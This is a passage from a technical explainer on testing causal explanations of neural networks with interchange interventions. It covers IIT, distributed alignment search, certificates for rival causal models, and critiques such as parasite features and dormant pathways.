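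The method is most useful for finding where a target model fails. Most of the experiments involved a single variable, and Li and colleagues expect large consistent groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Choosing swaps that separate rival explanations

Random swaps may never distinguish two target models that disagree only in rare situations. If two variables always have the same value in the data, neither IIA nor causal scrubbing can show which one a site holds. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a method for this problem.

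The researchers used a coloured version of the pointer task, in which the first of three digits selects one of the other two and the network classifies whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the ordinary images, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network can succeed by using either shape or colour. Standard image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answer 26 per cent of the time because the networks had learned to use colour.

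The method begins with all the candidate causal models that fit the ordinary data. It finds the lowest-cost intervention for which two candidates predict different outputs, performs it on the network, and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. It repeats this until the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every intervention below a chosen cost. If the true description of the network was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the network's output under all interventions below that cost, including those not yet run. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this guarantee a certificate and prove that no amount of ordinary data could provide one.

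The test covered 18 networks, with ten images each. Using interventions that recoloured or replaced digits, the method took an average of 13.6 steps per image to reach a certificate. A true description was among the candidates for 96 per cent of the images. In all 1,728 runs on those images, the certificate was correct to within 0.05 in output probability for every permitted intervention.

The method's weakness is that it requires the truth to be among the candidates. Three of the networks had a second path for the pointer that bypassed the internal unit meant to represent it. Setting that unit had no effect, although every candidate predicted that it would. The method tests only interventions for which the candidates' predictions differ, so it didn't test this shared assumption. With direct interventions on that unit and the largest cost limit, 97 per cent of the runs on these networks ended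 in a false certificate. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69 per cent of these false certificates.

Random checks are therefore still necessary. According to Khanzadeh and colleagues, catching an explanation that fails on a share ρ of interventions, with probability 1 − β, takes about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\rho}$$

random tests. To detect a failure rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent probability, a researcher needs about 300.

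These experiments suited the method unusually well because each digit's information passed through a single known unit. In most networks, a researcher would first have to find an alignment. IIT supplies one, so it is reasonable to apply the method to networks trained with it.

### An order for the tests

The cheapest tests come first, since a failure in one of them can make the later ones pointless.

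1. Measure behavioural accuracy on held-out and shifted data, using answers that don't come from the target model. Record how many inputs the network gets wrong, and use the rest for the swaps.
2. Calculate the idle baseline for each variable. This requires only the target model and the chosen pairs. If the baseline is close to 100 per cent, choose different pairs.
3. Measure IIA on held-out pairs for each variable, with separate scores for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that shouldn't. Run the same tests on a network trained without IIT.
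4. Swap several variables together, each from its own source.
5. Give the units outside the alignment states from random inputs, first one at a time and then together. The output should stay the same if the target model is meant to be complete.
6. Sort the failures by input, and calculate a new baseline for any group where the target model seems to work.
7. Write at least one rival target model that gives the same ordinary answers, and run the swaps on which the two disagree.
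8. Finish with about 300 independent random swaps that played no part in training or in the earlier tests. If the network passes them all, its failure rate on swaps of that kind is probably below 1 per cent.

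## Whether passing the intervention tests is enough

Suppose that a network answers correctly and matches its target model under every swap a researcher tries. The researcher would like to conclude that the target model is a faithful explanation, meaning that it accurately represents the process behind the network's answers. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The network gives the target model's output on ordinary inputs and after every matching swap.
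2. The network does the target model's work itself, and the method that located the variables does none of it.
3. A swap changes the output through the same steps that the network uses on ordinary inputs.
4. No target model with different steps passes the same tests.
5. The network's behaviour in the mixed states that swaps create is a good guide to its behaviour in ordinary states.

Behavioural accuracy and IIA measure only whether the network's outputs agree with the causal model's. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) accept that this agreement is necessary for a faithful explanation but argue that it is not sufficient.

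The main objections concern methods that search for a variable in a trained network whose weights stay fixed. IIT fixes the variable's location and changes the weights, so these objections may apply to it differently or not at all.

### Learning where a variable is stored

Assigning a variable to particular units assumes that those units hold it. An ordinary trained network may instead spread one variable over many units and use each unit for several variables. For example, suppose that a network stores two numbers, a and b, in two units:

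$$H_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad H_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose a = 1 and b = 3 in the base input, and a = 5 and b = 1 in the source input. Copying H₁ from the source produces the state for a = 2 and b = 4, values that appear in neither input. The combination (H₁ + H₂)/√2 always equals a, and copying its value instead changes a to 5 and leaves b at 3.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such combinations by training. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many dimensions, k, the variable may occupy. The search then learns a matrix R that rotates the activations without stretching them. Each training step goes as follows:

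1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record the layer's activations, h_b and h_s.
2. Multiply both by R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activations with those of the source.
4. Undo the rotation and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the output with the target model's answer, and adjust R to reduce the error.

When k is 1, the swap moves the base activations along a single direction v:

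$$h' = h_b + \langle v,\, h_s - h_b\rangle\, v$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which measures how far the two states differ along v.

Distributed alignment search uses essentially the same loss as IIT, but it keeps the weights fixed and learns the site, which IIT fixes beforehand. The researcher therefore no longer has to know which units hold the variable, but the test also becomes easier to pass. A layer of 768 units has only 768 single units to try, whereas a direction in that layer has 767 continuously adjustable parameters, and the search tunes them to increase the same agreement that later counts as evidence.

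The rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function applied to the activations before the swap. Each kind assumes something different about how networks store information:

| Alignment map | Assumption about storage |
|---|---|
| None | Each variable has its own units |
| Rotation | Each variable has its own directions, at right angles to the others |
| Any invertible linear map | Each variable has its own directions, at any angle |
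| Non-linear invertible map | A variable may follow curves or more complicated shapes |

There is good reason to consider non-linear maps. For example, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

### A powerful map can match any network to any algorithm

Once a researcher allows every invertible map, the test stops distinguishing between algorithms. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that some map will match any network to any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

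- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

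The proof uses a map that performs the algorithm's computation itself. Since activations identify the input, the map can encode the input's identity in every coordinate. After a swap, the coordinates together identify both the base and the source. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into activations that produce the required answer.

In three-digit addition with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), swapping in the source's sum of the first two digits should change the answer to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The map can translate the mixture into a state very close to the network's ordinary state for (4, 4, 4), and the network will then output 12 even if it never adds the first two digits.

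Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that could not do the task. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the indirect object task, in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name. The target model had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a non-linear map, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100 per cent IIA. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. With rotations, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

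Causal abstraction also requires perfect behavioural accuracy, so a test of ordinary behaviour would rule out the random models. But that test can't detect a network that reaches the right answers by different steps, which is the case the theorem covers.

The choice of map can also change what a researcher concludes about a trained network. In a second experiment, a small network received two pairs of vectors and judged whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither, rather than in only one. Rotations recovered the result of each pair's comparison in the early layers, but much less clearly in the third. Non-linear maps recovered both results almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent loss of information in the third layer depended on the map.

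One reply is that the theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. A language-model map had low IIA on names that were absent from its training data. In the vector task, a third algorithm needed a copy of the first vector, and its IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. With 1,000 training examples instead of 1.28 million, a non-linear map matched that algorithm on over 99 per cent of the training examples, which suggests that it memorised them.

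Testing a map on new inputs is therefore a useful check, but it doesn't settle how powerful the map should be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the variables linearly. Otherwise, it offers no general rule and leaves researchers to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

The theorem does not apply to standard IIT, which has no map to train. The swap copies whole units, so any agreement has to come from the network's own weights. But IIT trains those weights, so the layers before the site could learn to identify the whole input, and the layers after it could learn to look up an answer for each mixture. Testing on held-out inputs should expose simple memorisation of this kind. These consequences for IIT are inferred from the method, because the experiments used networks that were either trained in the ordinary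 way or untrained. The original objection would still apply in full if a researcher checked an IIT network by searching it with a powerful map.

### A swap can switch on a dormant pathway

The proof above doesn't apply to rotations, which are too limited, but rotations can still mislead. *Is this the subspace you are looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) described an interpretability illusion in which a swap changes the output through a normally inactive pathway. Sutter and colleagues explain that the illusion combines a direction that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output with one that can change the output but doesn't vary between inputs.

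A network with three units shows how this works. Let c be −1 for "no" and 1 for "yes". Let d be a copy of c that nothing reads, and let s be a unit that is zero on every input. The network answers "yes" when c + 2s is positive. Swapping d alone has no effect, and neither does swapping s alone, because it replaces zero with zero.

Now swap along the direction halfway between d and s. If the base is a "no" and the source a "yes", the sources differ from the base by 2 in d and by 0 in s. The swap adds 1 to each:

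| | c | d | s | c + 2s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| After the swap | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The reverse swap turns "yes" into "no", and a swap between two inputs with the same answer changes nothing. This direction therefore has an IIA of 100 per cent, although the network gets all its ordinary answers from c.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using directions which later layers ignore doesn't by itself make an explanation unfaithful. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, a network may store a variable along a direction that later layers respond to only in part. A swap along that direction would also change the part they ignore, without doing any harm. Sutter and colleagues add that, according to the reply, whether something counts as an illusion depends on one's definition of causality.

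The reply shows that an ignored component does not always indicate an illusion. Its argument is less convincing for the three-unit network, where the swap works only because it gives s a value that s never otherwise has.

IIT can't produce this exact illusion at its site. It copies whole units, so if s belongs to the site, the swap copies a zero. But a unit in a later layer can be dormant on ordinary inputs and active after a swap. Consider a network for three-digit addition whose site H holds the first sum. It also computes the whole answer separately, along with a correction:

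$$H = x + y, \qquad T = x + y + z, \qquad D = H - (x+y), \qquad \text{output} = T + D$$

D compares H with a second copy of x + y, which the network computes elsewhere.

| | H | T | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) without a swap | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 2, 3) with H from (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

This network gives the right answer after every swap at H, so its IIT loss is zero. But on every ordinary input, D is zero and the answer comes from T. No published experiment cited here shows IIT producing such a network, but the loss does not rule it out.

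Whether the two-step addition model explains this network depends on what counts as an explanation. If it is enough to identify causes, meaning anything whose change would change the output, the model succeeds, because H is a cause in that sense and the output always equals H + z. The model fails if an explanation has to describe how the network computes its ordinary answers, because H plays no part in computing them.

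The usual check, replacing H with its average, would not reveal the second route, because D would respond to the average just as it responds to a swap, and the answers would be wrong. Holding D at zero is a better check, because ordinary answers would stay right but swaps at H would stop working. In a large network, a researcher could look for units that are nearly constant on ordinary inputs but vary after swaps. The strictness loss, which penalises effects from unassigned units, would also flag this network, because taking T from (4, 5, 6) changes the answer for (1, 2, 3) from 6 to 15.

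### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues show that a swap can mislead even without a dormant pathway, by joining two directions that the network uses for unrelated purposes. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the other steers the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

Their main example joins the gender of a sentence's subject to the number of its verb. English has no such rule, but a target model can require one:

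- "The man next to the counter" takes "is".
- "The woman next to the counter" takes "are".

We can add a unit g to a language model that handles English correctly, with g set to −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. No other part of the model uses g, so the model's outputs stay the same. Suppose the model also has a direction n that controls the verb. The model produces "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive, and n is −1 for every singular subject.

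A linear map can read a difference along one direction, r, and write it along another, w:

$$h' = h_b + \langle r,\, h_s - h_b\rangle\, w$$

A rotation has to use the same direction for both. Let the base be the sentence about the man and the source the sentence about the woman, so that they differ by 2 in g and by 0 in n:

| Kind of swap | Direction read (g, n) | Direction written (g, n) | g after | n after | Verb |
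|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit g alone | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | is |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 0 | On the boundary |
| Linear map | (1, 0) | (1, 1.5) | 1 | 2 | are |

The linear map succeeds because it can amplify the difference between the two genders' values of g. A rotation can't, but it would also succeed if those values were further apart. With values of −3 and 3, the same rotation would move n from −1 to 2.

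Sutter and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A suitable linear map exists if one direction separates the two groups, another steers the output, and the groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. The two directions can be unrelated, even orthogonal. A second theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

The proof assumes that an unchanged answer is correct, which is true only if the network already follows the rule on ordinary inputs. An English model doesn't follow the gender rule, so it would fail a test of behavioural accuracy.

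### Two experiments with parasite features

The first experiment trained maps for the gender rule on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. The maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations. They rotated the activations, applied a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and swapped one. In Pythia-1b, these maps changed the verb more strongly than rotations did.

The researchers repeated the test in two other models. The scores are logarithms, so a score of 2.83 means the swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17.

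| Model | Best score with a rotation | Best score with the extra linear step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5b | 2.03 | 2.83 |

The rotation did just as well in GPT2-medium. Sutter and colleagues suggest that rotations may find parasite features there too, but they leave the question open.

They regard the gender rule as harmless because no researcher would propose it as an explanation. The second experiment is more worrying because its rule is one that researchers have proposed. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and a published interpretability benchmark suggests that such a model may use a variable for carrying the one, as people do. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so if the base is 27 + 64 and the carry value is taken from 18 + 11, the answer should fall to 81.

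Rotations could not align this variable, but the slightly more flexible maps could, and they worked best in layer 20. The researchers then trained maps to make the carry change the sum by a different amount. For every amount from 1 to 9, the swaps gave the intended answer at least 96.6 per cent of the time. Since ordinary addition never requires a carried one to add 7, for example, success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama normally uses this direction to add 10.

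Two further checks support the same conclusion. In the first, the researchers moved the activations around the two-dimensional space that the map had found. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but a perpendicular direction controlled the answer. In a comparison with genuine subject-verb agreement, one direction could do both. In the second check, the researchers removed the two-dimensional space entirely, and accuracy on addition fell only to 98.8 per cent. Removing random two-dimensional spaces left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average, with a spread of 0.13.

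The drop to 98.8 is larger than that spread, so the model may make some use of the space, but addition hardly depends on it. Sutter and colleagues warn that language models can compensate for missing parts. They don't claim that Llama has no carry variable, which could exist in a non-linear form.

Testing on new inputs doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, Llama read a description of a meal or some entertainment and judged its sentiment. The researchers trained a map to make the topic control the answer, then tested it on nouns and adjectives absent from training. Swapping the topic still made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other. A control like the one with different sums is more informative, because if a site can produce absurd effects as easily as the proposed one, its success with the proposed effect is weak evidence for the proposal.

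The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent. This is a weakness because Sutter and colleagues use that term informally and say it is hard to define for a neural network. Independence is clear from grammar in the case of the gender rule, but in a less familiar task, researchers could disagree about whether two directions are causally independent.

Standard IIT copies the values of whole units, so it can't read along one direction and write along another. Training could still connect gender to the verb through the weights. But that connection would be part of the network itself, so it would normally affect ordinary sentences too, where the task loss would penalise errors such as "The woman next to the counter are".

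Ordinary behaviour offers no such protection when the rule gives the right answers, as carrying does. IIT could add a working carry variable, with a correction that operates only after swaps, and leave the network's normal method of adding unchanged. This possibility is an inference from the addition network above.

### Several target models can pass

Even when a swap works through the network's normal steps, another target model may pass the same tests. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Everything, everywhere, all at once*. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they showed that several algorithms can match one network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of that network.

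Suppose a network stores three digits, x, y and z, in separate units, H₁, H₂ and H₃, and outputs their sum. One target model adds x and y first and assigns that sum to H₁ and H₂. A rival model adds y and z first and assigns that sum to H₂ and H₃. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input be (4, 5, 7). Replacing the intermediate sum with its value from the source gives 9 + 3 = 12 in the first model and 1 + 12 = 13 in the rival. The network also gives 12 when H₁ and H₂ are swapped, and 13 when H₂ and H₃ are swapped. Both models have an IIA of 100 per cent on every pair of inputs, but the network never computes either intermediate sum, because it adds all three digits in one step.

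Finding a swap on which the two models disagree doesn't help here, because each model is right about its own site. One possible reply is that both are accurate summaries, since each correctly predicts the result of replacing two digits together, and neither has to be the only correct description. This is a reasonable defence of using a target model for prediction, but it gives up the claim that the network performs the additions in a particular order.

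IIT alone doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the researcher chose H₁ and H₂ as the site for x + y, this network would have zero IIT loss without adding the two digits there. A narrower site would help. A single unit feeding directly into a linear output would have to hold x + y itself, up to a change of scale and a constant, because no other value would give the right answer after every swap. This suggests that the explanation should include the size of the site and the layers after it.

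Some evidence suggests that training towards different algorithms leaves different traces. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without anyone having to describe it. The method generates a variant of the first network that should work in the same way, then checks whether the variant's internal states resemble the first network's more than the second's. If neither network's states are consistently closer over many variants, the score is close to 1.

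The researchers tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting. They used strict IIT to make 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with a counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

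These scores are evidence that the chosen target model affected the internal states, even though all 600 networks did the same task almost equally well. But the method measures how much networks resemble each other, so it can't show that a network performs the steps in its target model. For example, two networks like the adder above could resemble each other closely while both add three digits at once.

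### States outside the normal range

The last objection is that a swap may put the network in a state so unusual that its response is little evidence of how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies such states. According to Sutter and colleagues, the paper distinguishes harmless divergence, in which the unusual part has no effect on the output, from pernicious divergence, in which the swap activates something that ordinary inputs do not.

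The dormant pathway is an example of pernicious divergence. Sutter and colleagues also classify parasite features as pernicious, but note that they can be harder to detect. The swap may move a sentence about a woman to a state that the network normally reaches for a plural subject. That state is normal even though the swap shouldn't lead to it, so checking that swapped states look normal can't rule out a parasite feature.

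In some tasks, a researcher can compare a mixed state with the ordinary state it is supposed to resemble. For example, swapping the first sum from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) gives a sum of 9 and a third digit of 3, the same values as for the ordinary input (4, 5, 3). If the network keeps only those two values, the two states should be identical. Any difference means the site or the rest of the network carries other information.

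The network for logical "and" shows that IIT can correct the output without reducing this difference. After the training update, a swap that should represent (true, true) gives hidden values of 0.5012 and 0.5512, while the real input gives 0.5512 and 0.6012. The swapped values are both 0.05 too low, exactly as they were before the update, but the network now gives the right answer in this unusual state.

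This isn't necessarily a fault, since a useful network should tolerate small errors in its internal values. But the IIT loss contains no term for the distance between mixed and ordinary states, so it doesn't directly prevent a much larger difference. A researcher could add such a term when a matching ordinary input exists, but sometimes none does. For example, if every patient with a certain hidden condition takes a drug, no ordinary input represents a patient who has the condition and doesn't take the drug. The target model still specifies an answer for that patient, but there is no ordinary state to compare with.

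IIT also changes what a successful swap is evidence of. An ordinary network is never trained on the mixed state that a swap creates, so its output could easily have disagreed with the target model's. IIT trains the network on such states, so agreement is partly a result of that training. Tests on new pairs of inputs can show that the agreement generalises, but evidence about the network's ordinary computation has to come from its behaviour without swaps and the pathways active then.
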